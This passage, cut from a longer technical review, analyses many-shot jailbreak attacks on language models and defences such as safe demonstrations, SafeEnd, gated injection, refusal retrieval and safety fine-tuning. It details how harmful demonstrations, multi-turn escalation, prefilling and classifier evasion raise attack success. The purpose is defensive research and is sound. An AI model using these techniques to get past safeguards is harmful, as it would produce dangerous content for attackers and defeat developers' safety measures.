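If the evidence per demonstration is constant, each extra unit of evidence from the defender requires one more demonstration from the attacker, so $k$ grows linearly with $S$. If the evidence from the $i$-th demonstration falls as $1/\sqrt{i}$, $k$ grows roughly with the square of the evidence needed.

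If it falls as $1/i$, each extra unit from the defender multiplies $k$ by about 2.7. As in the earlier example of logarithmic growth, the attacker could still succeed in theory, but would need roughly 58,000 demonstrations against two refusals, too many to fit in a 1-million-token window.

In the last row, each demonstration supplies 90% as much evidence as the one before, and the total can't exceed 10. Without safe demonstrations, the attack is much faster than in the $1/i$ case. But with two safe demonstrations the risk levels off at 80%, and with ten it stays below one in a million, however many harmful ones the attacker adds. The lower bound derived earlier also no longer guarantees that the attacker can approach the harmful mode's full risk, because its subtracted term contains $e^{mB - k\Delta}$ and never shrinks to zero if a finite total replaces $k\Delta$.

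The table favours the defender because every refusal in it counts at full value. If refusals overlap as harmful demonstrations do, and the $i$-th is worth only $2/i$, ten of them add up to 5.9 instead of 20. In the $1/i$ row, the attacker would then need about 370,000 harmful demonstrations instead of 500 billion. That is still too many for a current context window, but adding refusals would do much less to offset the extra harmful demonstrations that larger windows allow.

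One of Anil and colleagues' tests suggests that refusals at the front of a prompt do little against a long attack. They added refusals before an attack with 205 harmful demonstrations, and the success rate on requests involving deception fell only from 61% to 54%. That is a drop of 0.3 in log-odds, compared with an average of 1.4 from two refusals in the Vicuna experiment, where the attacks had at most ten harmful demonstrations. But the models differ, and the refusals in Anil and colleagues' test were much further from the final request, so the comparison can't show that overlap was the cause.

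### Which case do the measurements support?

Bigelow and colleagues' model, in which evidence grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, lies between the constant and $1/i$ cases. They derived the exponent from the power law. If the loss on the $n$-th demonstration exceeds its floor by $A n^{-\alpha}$, adding up the excess over $N$ demonstrations gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\, N^{1-\alpha}.$$

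They use this sum to set how fast the evidence grows. The evidence per demonstration then scales as $n^{-\alpha}$, which is constant at $\alpha = 0$ and equals the $1/i$ case at $\alpha = 1$. If $\alpha$ were above 1, the total evidence would stay finite however many demonstrations were added.

The step from loss to evidence is rough, because loss measures how unlikely an answer is under the model as a whole, whereas evidence measures how much better one mode predicts the answer than the other. In the plain two-mode theory, the loss eventually shrinks exponentially while the evidence per demonstration stays constant. The main support for the formula is therefore how well it predicts behaviour.

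It also predicts when the demonstrated persona becomes more likely than the model's default behaviour. That happens at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

where $b$ is the starting log-odds and $\gamma$ the strength of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues shifted $b$ by altering the models' internal activations and compared the predicted crossover points with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a defence that doubles the distance $-b$ makes the attacker need four times as many demonstrations.

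These experiments can't rule out a plateau, though. Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours they expected models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, which would exclude most behaviours on which an attack stalls.

The Bayesian law proposed by Arora and colleagues assumes constant evidence. In its simplest form, the probability of the next demonstrated example after $n$ examples is

$$\frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\kappa n + 1} + \rho_- P_-^{\kappa n + 1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\kappa n} + \rho_- P_-^{\kappa n}}.$$

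Here $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the prior weights of the demonstrated behaviour and the alternative, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of an example of the demonstrated kind under each behaviour. The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how efficiently the model learns from an example. Each example adds the same amount, $\kappa \ln(P_+/P_-)$, to the log-odds.

When Arora and colleagues used it to predict the rest of each curve on artificial data, its average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. On real assistants, the two laws fit about equally well. Those fits left out the last 10% of each context window because many of the models degraded there.

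A law with constant evidence and a law with shrinking evidence can therefore fit the same data about equally well, even though their estimates of how many demonstrations an attacker would need can differ by a factor of 100 or more. The data rule out very little about what happens beyond the lengths that researchers have tested. The $1/\sqrt{i}$ row is a more cautious guide for a defender than the $1/i$ row, because assuming that evidence shrinks faster than it does would make a fixed defence look stronger than it is.

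### Models on which the attack stalls

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, attacked Vicuna-7B, Starling-7B and several Llama models with harmful demonstrations. The attack worked on Vicuna and Starling but failed on the Llama models. On Llama, the demonstrations raised the probability of a harmful output, but the probability then plateaued. They concluded that the Llama models remained safe even with very many examples, and noted that this contradicted other work at the time.

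The contradiction with Anil and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because their power law includes a floor, $K$, below which the loss cannot fall. If $K$ is well above zero, the loss first falls along what looks like a power law and then flattens. With $K = 5$, a short answer's probability could not exceed about 0.7%, however many demonstrations were added. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in success rates on Claude 2.0, but their formula allows for one in other models.

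GPT-OSS-20B is a more recent example. Its compliance stayed low with up to 128 demonstrations, and Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI trained it to resist many-shot attacks. It is about two and a half times as large as Llama-3.1-8B, which complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations rose. Larger models therefore aren't always more vulnerable, and differences in training can matter more than size.

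Risk could plateau for at least two reasons, and the effect of safe demonstrations depends on which one applies. If the total evidence from harmful demonstrations has an upper limit, safe demonstrations lower the plateau permanently. If the model is already almost entirely in its harmful mode, and that mode itself usually refuses or answers badly, safe demonstrations only delay reaching the same plateau.

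An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by adding a few refusals to a prompt already at the plateau, then adding more harmful demonstrations. If the success rate fell and stayed down, the evidence from harmful demonstrations would have a limit, whereas a return to the old level would mean that the plateau is the success rate of the harmful mode itself. For GPT-OSS-20B, the plateau is so close to the starting rate that harmful demonstrations may simply supply hardly any evidence.

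### Success rates on newer models

Zhang and colleagues found no plateau in any of the seven models they tested in 2026, although they used at most 12 harmful demonstrations. Their text-only attacks gave these success rates:

| Harmful demonstrations | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
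| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |

Attacks with altered images also became more effective, and their success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 15.8% to 52.2%. This is good evidence that in-context attacks still affected leading models in 2026. The experimenters also used adversarially altered inputs in the tests with zero demonstrations, so the alterations alone can't explain the rise, but they may have increased the examples' effect on the models.

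On GPT-5.4, each demonstration raised the log-odds by an average of 0.31 over the first four, 0.07 over the next four and 0.12 over the last four. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with 0.23, 0.03 and 0.11. The early demonstrations clearly had the largest effect, but the gains didn't keep shrinking.

Twelve demonstrations are too few to show how the success rate would change as more are added. If each further demonstration added 0.12 to the log-odds, the success rate on GPT-5.4 would reach 95% at about 40 demonstrations. A curve in $\ln(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of demonstrations, drawn through the first and last measurements also fits fairly well. It predicts 30% at four demonstrations and 40% at eight, and would reach 95% only at about 680. The data are also compatible with the success rate levelling off somewhere above 47% and never reaching 95%.

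The Qwen models in the same experiment offer some support for the earlier finding about size. As the number of demonstrations increased to 12, the attack's success rate rose from 37.0% to 71.6% on the 2-billion-parameter model and from 20.8% to 60.3% on the 30-billion-parameter one. The larger model was safer at every number of demonstrations tested, but it learned somewhat more from them: its log-odds of a successful attack rose by about 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the smaller model.

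### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and giving them more time to do so can weaken a many-shot attack. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini by varying the attack's length and the amount of computation spent on reasoning. In the many-shot tests they describe most fully, the model had to solve math problems, including arithmetic, while the attacker's examples encouraged a wrong answer, such as always replying 42. Its instructions were to ignore the part of the prompt that the attacker controlled.

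The attacks generally succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and for many kinds of attack the success rate approached zero. In some settings the rate rose at first, possibly because a model needs some computation to follow the attacker's pattern.

This helps the defender because a company can increase reasoning time on every request without adding safe demonstrations. But the benefit may be smaller for harmful requests than for arithmetic. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning helped reliably when the rule was unambiguous. It didn't always reduce the success of other attacks, which rephrased harmful requests so that it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules. The mathematical tests therefore show that a model can learn to discount a long run of bad examples, but not that it will do so when the examples and the final request are ambiguous in this way.

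### Content or sheer length?

Adding demonstrations also makes a prompt longer, and length alone may weaken a model's refusals. Kim and colleagues make the strongest case for this. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, so the number of examples varied while the length stayed the same. Attack success depended mainly on length. On Llama models, repeating a single example worked better than using varied ones, and meaningless filler text worked about as well as real harmful examples, or better.

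Attack success also didn't rise steadily with prompt length. With a malicious instruction in the prompt, it was high at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. A theory in which every harmful demonstration adds evidence can't explain the fall.

Three limitations weaken these findings as evidence against the theory. The main experiments all included the malicious instruction, which could explain much of the attack's success. Kim and colleagues measured success on only 50 requests. The comparison of 128 long examples with 2,048 short ones assumes that a long example carries no more evidence than a short one. Arora and colleagues found that models trained on artificial data learned faster from longer examples, so 128 long examples might supply as much evidence as many more short ones.

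When there is no malicious instruction, the content of the demonstrations clearly matters. Dai and Patel gave Llama-3.1-8B 64 demonstrations in which an assistant complied with a request, and changed only how many of the requests were harmful. Compared with no demonstrations, compliance with the final harmful request fell by 10.5 percentage points when a quarter were harmful, rose by 7 when half were, and rose by 17 when three-quarters were. If length were the main cause, these three prompts should have had similar effects.

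Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With the number of harmful demonstrations fixed at eight, drawing them from eight topics instead of one raised the success rate of text attacks on GPT-5.4 from 26.2% to 41.9%. This also fits the idea that each added demonstration provides less new evidence because it overlaps with earlier ones. An attacker who can vary the topics may be able to slow that decline, at least until they run out of new kinds of example.

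Prompt length probably still has a separate effect. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that a long context can weaken refusals even when everything in it is harmless. If so, an attacker with a long prompt can do more than the number of harmful demonstrations suggests. A very large set of safe demonstrations would also be less attractive, because it lengthens every prompt, which could undo part of its benefit.

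## Can safe demonstrations work if they come last or are chosen in reply?

A safe demonstration can protect a model far better when it comes after the attacker's text than before it. In one experiment, a single fixed refusal at the end of the prompt cut the success rate of a many-shot attack to about 4%, and longer attacks did no better. This is the best evidence against a formula that only counts demonstrations, although it comes from one paper with some puzzling figures. In other defences, software examines the prompt and then decides whether to add safe demonstrations, or which ones to add. These defences also help, but one lost most of its benefit when the attacker targeted that software.

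### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues call the defence in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* SafeEnd. Its one safe demonstration follows the final request as well as the attacker's examples:

$$[x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k,\; x,\; u_1, r_1].$$

The demonstration is a question about getting around security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. The developer still chooses it before the attacker writes anything, but the attacker can't put any text after it.

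Chen and colleagues tested the effect of position by attacking Llama-3.1-8B with 32 harmful demonstrations and varying where the safe one appeared. They used requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar collection. The drops in log-odds are calculated from their success rates.

| Position of the safe demonstration | HarmBench | AdvBench | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 74.8% | – |
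| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| End | 4.2% | 4.5% | 3.7 to 4.1 |

The same refusal was about 15 times as effective at the end as at the start. It also worked much better than a version of Wei and colleagues' in-context defence with ten safe demonstrations, which cut the HarmBench success rate only to 55.0%.

Chen and colleagues then increased the number of harmful demonstrations from 32 to 256. With SafeEnd, the success rate never rose above about 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3 or 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

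They also tested the defence on models behind an API. Besides the many-shot attack, they used two that unfold over several turns. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, and X-Teaming uses AI agents that adapt the conversation to the model's replies. The table gives the attacks' success rates on AdvBench before and after adding SafeEnd.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
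|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | 10.1% → 4.3% | 10.2% → 4.0% |
| Crescendo | 100.0% → 0.0% | 88.9% → 0.0% |
| X-Teaming | 96.2% → 0.0% | 95.7% → 0.0% |

The many-shot attack was already fairly weak against these two models, so the multi-turn results are more impressive. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and the results may not carry over to their successors.

### Why would position matter so much?

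Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd with their account of demonstrations as temporary training steps, in which the safe demonstration counteracts the harmful ones. They propose that one safe example can offset dozens of harmful ones because safety training teaches a model to give much the same refusal to a huge variety of harmful requests. An example of that refusal should therefore have a large, concentrated effect, while the effects of harmful answers should be weaker and more scattered.

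That can't be the whole explanation. The refusal was identical in all three positions, so if it were that powerful by itself, it should also have worked at the start.

Their formula has a further problem. It adds the two pushes together in the model's representation of the attacker's request, $x$:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

The usual kind of language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. Wang and colleagues use this restriction in their theory of few-shot defences. A refusal that comes after the request therefore can't change how the model represents the request, and can only affect later computation, including the answer. Chen and colleagues measured the drift that harmful demonstrations cause, but not whether the safe demonstration reverses it.

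Recency is a simpler explanation. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful examples and 32 harmless, helpful ones in five orders. Three of the four models complied most often when the harmful examples came last, just before the request. Putting the harmful examples first lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points on Gemma-4-31B, 19 on Llama-3.1-8B and 13 on OLMo-3.1-32B. Order made little difference to GPT-OSS-20B, which resisted the examples in every arrangement.

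Harmful examples in the middle had almost the same effect as harmful examples at the start. Dai and Patel conclude that the effect depends on whether any harmful examples are close to the request. This result differs somewhat from the SafeEnd experiment, where the middle was clearly better than the start. Neither result fits the U-shaped pattern that Wang and colleagues take from earlier research, in which models use information in the middle of a long prompt the least.

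Dai and Patel's result supports putting refusals after the attacker's examples, but only indirectly, since they tested no refusals. They also put all their examples before the request, so they didn't test the position that SafeEnd uses.

### A fixed defence that holds for every k

Recency could in principle allow one safe demonstration to withstand any number of harmful ones. In the earlier example where each demonstration counted for 80% as much as the one after it, the risk approached 60% with the safe demonstrations at the front. Moving one safe demonstration to the end changes that. If $\rho$ is the discount, and $a$ and $b$ are again the values of a harmful and a safe demonstration before it applies, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

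$$\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + a(\rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^k) - b,$$

which can never exceed

$$\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \frac{a\rho}{1-\rho} - b.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $\rho = 0.8$, this limit is about −2.6. In the simple case where only the harmful mode complies, the risk then stays below 7% for every $k$.

The example gives a drop similar to the measured one, from 58.0% to 4.2%, but only because of the numbers used in it. With 32 harmful demonstrations and the safe one in the middle, it predicts a risk of about 58%, almost the same as with the safe one at the start, but the measured rate was 42.5%. The real discount is probably less steep, at least over short distances.

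Whether the defence has a limit depends on how quickly a demonstration's weight falls over long distances from the end of the prompt. If the weight were inversely proportional to that distance, so that the tenth demonstration from the end counted a tenth as much as the last, the evidence from $k$ harmful demonstrations would grow roughly as $\ln k$, and the attacker would eventually win. Results from three positions in a prompt with 32 harmful demonstrations can't show whether the weight falls this slowly or faster.

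### Which request does the model answer?

SafeEnd places another request and a refusal of it after the attacker's request, which makes it unclear what the model should respond to. If software adds the pair as real conversation turns, the conversation already ends with an assistant reply. If it pastes the pair into the user's message, that message contains the attacker's request followed by a short sample dialogue. Chen and colleagues give the order of the text but don't say which arrangement they used.

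In either arrangement, the model might respond to the question about security checks or simply repeat the refusal. The judge would count both as failed attacks, although the model would never have considered the attacker's request. A conversation also can't gradually escalate if the model keeps responding to something else. This could explain one of the paper's stranger results, a success rate of exactly 0.0% in all 16 tests of SafeEnd against multi-turn attacks, across four models and two sets of requests.

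The tests on harmless tasks count against this explanation, provided that Chen and colleagues formatted the prompts in the same way for these tests. If models usually answered the wrong request, their scores would have collapsed. But Llama-3.1-8B's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 7.1 to 7.0.

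They might still do so less reliably after a long run of harmful examples, where the appended request looks like one more item in the series. Checking whether the refusals mention the attacker's topic would help settle this, as would replacing the appended refusal with a helpful answer to a harmless question. If the attack still failed with a harmless example at the end, much of the defence's effect would come from interrupting the run of harmful examples.

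### How much of the argument survives?

The additive formula fails in this experiment. It predicts that one safe demonstration and 32 harmful ones give the same risk in any order, but the attack's measured success rate varied from 58.0% to 4.2% depending on the order. A developer who measured the value of a refusal at the start of a prompt would badly underestimate its value at the end.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the undefended attack was most successful at 64 harmful demonstrations, so adding more had stopped helping the attacker even without SafeEnd. This makes the tests with up to 256 demonstrations less decisive than they look. It also means that the lower bound's assumption, that each added demonstration pushes the model by at least a minimum amount, fails here.

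On Qwen2.5-7B, the undefended success rate did keep rising, from 22.0% to 39.5%, but only by about 0.8 in log-odds. If SafeEnd lowered the log-odds by a constant amount and the defended attack succeeded 3.5% of the time at 256 demonstrations, it would have succeeded about 1.5% of the time at 32. Both figures are within the reported range, so the results don't rule out a slow rise under SafeEnd.

Even if risk does rise this way, the defence could hold in practice. Qwen's log-odds rose by about 0.28 each time the number of demonstrations doubled. If that continued, an attacker would need roughly 330,000 demonstrations to bring the success rate back to 39.5%. This extrapolation is very rough, but that is far more demonstrations than any current context window can hold.

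The reported baselines also don't quite agree. The main table lists undefended success rates of 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen at 32 harmful demonstrations. The text reports the Llama figure at 64 demonstrations and describes the Qwen figure as the peak of a rise from 22.0%. Perhaps the table gives each model's worst result at any length. In that case, Llama's undefended rate at 32 demonstrations was below 63.5%, and a refusal at the start may have had even less effect than it seemed to. The main finding still holds because the comparison between positions doesn't depend on the baseline.

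A bigger gap is that the defence hasn't been tested against attackers who know about it. Chen and colleagues call for work with more adaptive adversaries. Because the appended demonstration never changes, an attacker could try to learn its wording and write earlier text that changes how the model interprets it. The paper gives no success rate for such an attack, and one can't be inferred from its results for standard attacks.

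Like other in-context defences, SafeEnd works only if someone other than the attacker controls part of the prompt, in this case the end. It therefore offers no protection when attackers run an open-weight model themselves.

### Adding safe demonstrations only when a prompt looks risky

Zhang and colleagues' defence adds five safe demonstrations between the attacker's examples and the final request when a detector is unsure about a prompt. The detector is a small classifier that scores each prompt between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to cause harm. Prompts scoring below a lower threshold, $\tau_\ell$, go to the model unchanged, and those scoring above an upper threshold, $\tau_u$, get a direct refusal.

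A training procedure sets the thresholds by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{util}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}.$$

The first term is small when the defended model gives correct answers to harmless questions, and the second is small when it gives safe responses to harmful ones. The weight $\mu$ sets the balance between them. Hard thresholds make the output jump, which leaves no slope to use for training, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with smooth curves during training.

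They set $\mu$ to 0.7. Raising it to 1.0 reduced the success rate of text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B from 24.4% to 22.1%, but lowered the model's average score on ordinary tasks from 71.5 to 70.1. The table compares the main version with simpler defences on the same model.

| Defence | Success of text attacks | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 72.1 |
| Five refusals in every prompt | 41.0% | 71.6 |
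| Five "benign responses" to altered images in every prompt | 36.5% | 70.3 |
| Gated injection | 24.4% | 71.5 |

The gated defence was clearly the most effective of these and kept nearly all of the model's ordinary performance. Most of the benefit came from the demonstrations, which the software inserted into 77.8% of the harmful text prompts. It refused another 21.5% outright. The attack succeeded 30.1% of the time without the direct refusals and 45.1% of the time without the demonstrations.

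The 30.1% figure is surprisingly low. A gate can only withhold demonstrations from some prompts, so on harmful prompts it shouldn't do better than adding the same demonstrations to every prompt. Yet with five "benign responses" added to every prompt, the success rate was 36.5%. Position might explain the difference, since the gated defence puts its demonstrations immediately before the request and the simpler one may have put them elsewhere. That would fit the recency results, but it would conflict with Zhang and colleagues' own conclusion that accumulated evidence matters regardless of its placement.

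Even in that favourable position, five demonstrations reduced the log-odds of success by only about 1.0, whereas SafeEnd's single demonstration reduced them by nearly 4. The models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the size of the gap suggests that placing a safe demonstration after the request has an effect beyond making it more recent than the harmful examples.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who targets their defence. This attacker altered prompts to lower the classifier's score while keeping the attack effective. The largest alterations raised the success rate of text attacks from 24.4% to 45.2%, which cancelled almost three-quarters of the defence's benefit. A classifier made more resistant to such changes reduced the rate to 39.2%. That is only slightly better than the 41.0% achieved by putting five refusals in every prompt,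 which uses no classifier and so can't be attacked this way. However, the 41.0% was measured against the ordinary attack.

The defence is also weaker against varied harmful demonstrations. In one example, it held when the demonstrations came from two categories of harm, but it and the other defences all failed when the demonstrations came from four. Zhang and colleagues suggested choosing safe demonstrations to match each category, but decided against it because it would add complexity and require more training.

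### Matching the refusals to the attack

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* describes a system that tries to match its demonstrations to the attack. It starts with a pool of 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. A separate model converts every request into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a new prompt arrives, the system finds the most similar requests in the pool and places a few of them, with their refusals, before the prompt. If someone reports a new kind of jailbreak, developers can add examples of it to the pool without retraining the model.

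The experimenters tested the system against an in-context attack with 50 harmful demonstrations. The system reduced the attack's average success rate across three small open models from 45.4% to 7.4%, while a fixed set of safe demonstrations reduced it to 20.3%. The benefit varied by model, and the attack still succeeded 14.0% of the time on the Qwen model, compared with 0.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.

This fixed defence did much better than the similar one in Chen and colleagues' SafeEnd paper. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the attack success rate from 34.5% to 14.5%, whereas the SafeEnd paper's version cut it only from 63.5% to 55.0%. Differences in the attacks, the judges, and the number and wording of the demonstrations could all have contributed. How much a new defence appears to improve on in-context defence depends heavily on how the experimenters set up the older one.

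Choosing relevant examples seems to matter more than adding many. The average success rate of two newer jailbreaks fell from 55.9% with no demonstrations to 18.5% with two retrieved demonstrations and 16.2% with four. Ren and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they defended against poisoned examples. Carefully chosen clean examples worked better than random ones, and adding more helped less after about six.

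Prefilling attacks show even more clearly why the content of a demonstration matters. The attacker writes the first few words of the assistant's answer and the model continues from there, so the attacker's text again comes last. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that demonstrations of ordinary refusals did little to help. On Vicuna-7B, they lowered the attack's success rate on AdvBench only from 92.1% to 91.2%, and increasing their number from two to 16 made little difference on the three models tested. Other demonstrations showed the model how to recover from a prefilled opening. In these, the assistant began to comply, then wrote "however" and refused, and that rate fell to 16.0%.

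The retrieval experiments always used 50 harmful demonstrations, so they don't show whether the protection lasts against longer attacks. An attacker might also influence which refusals the system retrieves, because the search query includes the attacker's text. The paper acknowledges that the system may perform poorly on attacks unlike those in the pool, and that people still need to check new refusals before adding them.

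### The cost to ordinary users

When Zhang and colleagues added eight safe demonstrations to every prompt, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B's average score on ordinary tasks fell from 59.2 to 56.1, a larger drop than the 30-billion-parameter model's. Their gated defence largely avoids this loss because it leaves most harmless prompts unchanged, but it adds a delay of 9% to 18%, depending on the model.

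SafeEnd has smaller side effects because it adds only one short example. Llama-3.1-8B's average over seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and GPT-4o's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 93.8% to 93.6%. With 64 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds of delay on Llama, compared with 0.3 seconds for ten safe demonstrations.

The retrieval system needs more computing power. With four retrieved demonstrations, the time to complete a standard knowledge test rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. The search accounted for 13.3 seconds of the increase, and the rest came from generating answers to longer prompts. The search model also used 29 gigabytes of graphics memory, nearly as much as the model it was protecting.

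The defence's effect on answer quality is harder to judge. On a programming test, Llama's score fell from 61.6% to 57.3%, while Qwen's rose from 67.1% to 78.7%. Examples of refusals are unlikely to have made Qwen that much better at programming. Chance or a change in how it formatted its answers is a more plausible explanation, so the small average gain the paper reports is weak evidence that the defence is harmless.

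Safe demonstrations can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Xue and colleagues found that their "however" demonstrations caused serious over-refusal on most of the models they tested, and that larger models were no better. Chen and colleagues saw hardly any increase with SafeEnd. Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, and Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on OKTest, a similar set. They tested over-refusal only on these two small open models, so it is unknown whether SafeEnd would make GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more harmless questions.

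## Can training make a model resist harmful demonstrations?

Training can make harmful demonstrations much less effective. But most of the safety training that researchers have studied only made the model initially less likely to comply, and an attacker can make up for that with more demonstrations. In a 2025 experiment, training a small model largely removed the attacker's benefit from adding demonstrations while preserving ordinary in-context learning, but the experiment tested only attacks about as long as those used in training.

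### Starting weight or evidence?

In the two-mode theory, training could change the prior weight of the harmful mode, $\lambda$, or the evidence that the model takes from each demonstration, which is at least $\Delta$. Without safe demonstrations, the risk comes within $\epsilon$ of the harmful mode's once $k$ reaches $\frac{1}{\Delta}\ln\frac{2}{\lambda\epsilon}$. Cutting $\lambda$ to a tenth of its value raises that number by

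$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln\frac{20}{\lambda\epsilon} - \ln\frac{2}{\lambda\epsilon}\right) = \frac{\ln 10}{\Delta} \approx \frac{2.3}{\Delta}.$$

Each further tenfold cut adds the same number of demonstrations, whereas cutting $\Delta$ to a tenth multiplies the total by ten. The table shows how many harmful demonstrations are enough when $\epsilon = 0.05$.

| | $\Delta = 1$ | $\Delta = 0.1$ | $\Delta = 0.01$ |
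|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 9 | 83 | 830 |
| $\lambda = 0.001$ | 11 | 106 | 1,060 |
| $\lambda = 0.0001$ | 13 | 129 | 1,290 |

As long as $\Delta$ is above zero, some number of demonstrations is enough to overcome a fixed defence. With $\lambda = 0.01$, $\Delta$ would have to fall below about 0.002 for that number to exceed the roughly 3,700 demonstrations that fit in a 1-million-token window. The limit on fixed defences disappears only if the evidence from each demonstration falls to zero or its total stays finite, even for the strongest demonstrations an attacker can find. If training weakened only typical demonstrations, the attacker would just choose more carefully.

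The figure of $2.3/\Delta$ applies when every demonstration supplies the same evidence. If the total evidence grows more slowly, as in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, lowering the prior causes a larger increase in the number of demonstrations an attacker needs. If $k$ demonstrations supply evidence of $\sqrt{k}$, cutting $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number that makes the two modes equally likely from about 21 to about 48. If they supply $\ln k$, the same cut multiplies that number by ten.

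Training that lowers $\Delta$ could also make safe demonstrations more effective. In the lower bound for mixed prompts, each safe demonstration can offset up to $B/\Delta$ harmful ones, where $B$ is the most evidence a refusal can supply. If $\Delta$ fell from 1 to 0.1 and $B$ stayed at 2, this limit would rise from 2 to 20. But if training made the model less responsive to every kind of demonstration, $B$ would fall too, and the gain could disappear.

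### Delaying the attack

Anil and colleagues measured how the intercept (starting height) and slope (steepness) of their power law change during safety training. They tested supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets higher rewards for better responses. The intercept rose during both kinds of training, but the slope didn't fall.

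They then trained models against the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote harmless responses to attacks with up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested the fine-tuned model on attacks with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten demonstrations. The intercept again rose and the slope hardly changed. Giving these attacks a larger share of the training prompts, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

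For this reason, Anil and colleagues concluded that training had delayed the attack without removing it. They accepted that a delay might be enough for a model with a short context window, but noted that an attacker could lower the intercept again by adding a second kind of jailbreak. A lasting solution would have to reduce the slope or raise the floor on the loss, and their training didn't noticeably change the floor either. They left open whether a different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

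Anil and colleagues' result is strong evidence against simply doing more of the same training, but weaker evidence that training can't change the slope. The targeted training used short attacks, and the test attacks were only up to three times as long. They also judged the training by the model's loss on particular harmful answers. That loss depends partly on the answers' style, so training could make a model refuse more reliably while leaving part of the measured slope in place.

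Anil and colleagues also found that after enough supervised fine-tuning, examples of harmless answers no longer made harmless answers more likely, while harmful examples still had their effect. The harmless examples probably stopped helping because the model already gave harmless answers. If examples of refusals also stop helping, this kind of training would make a fixed set of safe demonstrations nearly redundant without weakening the attack's growth. This is only a possibility, because they didn't test refusals and harmful demonstrations together in the trained models.

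Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that developers may spend too little computation on safety training compared with the original training on text. Among their small artificial models, larger ones needed more fine-tuning to suppress an unwanted behaviour. They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, and this made correct outputs less likely on the task it was supposed to favour.

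### Fine-tuning on disguised attacks

The best evidence that training can change the slope comes from *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which combines fine-tuning with input sanitisation. Sanitisation removes any real user and assistant labels from the text a user submits, so an attacker can only imitate a conversation with invented labels.

Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks in which the assistant repeatedly answered harmful requests or insulted the user before giving an appropriate final response. Half of these attacks used the genuine labels and half used random invented ones, so the model also saw the attacks that would still be possible after sanitisation. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve in-context learning.

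The table shows how often the model gave an inappropriate answer after 48 harmful demonstrations, or after 28 for the third set of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers, and each figure comes from 100 attacks.

| Test requests | No defence | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
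| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

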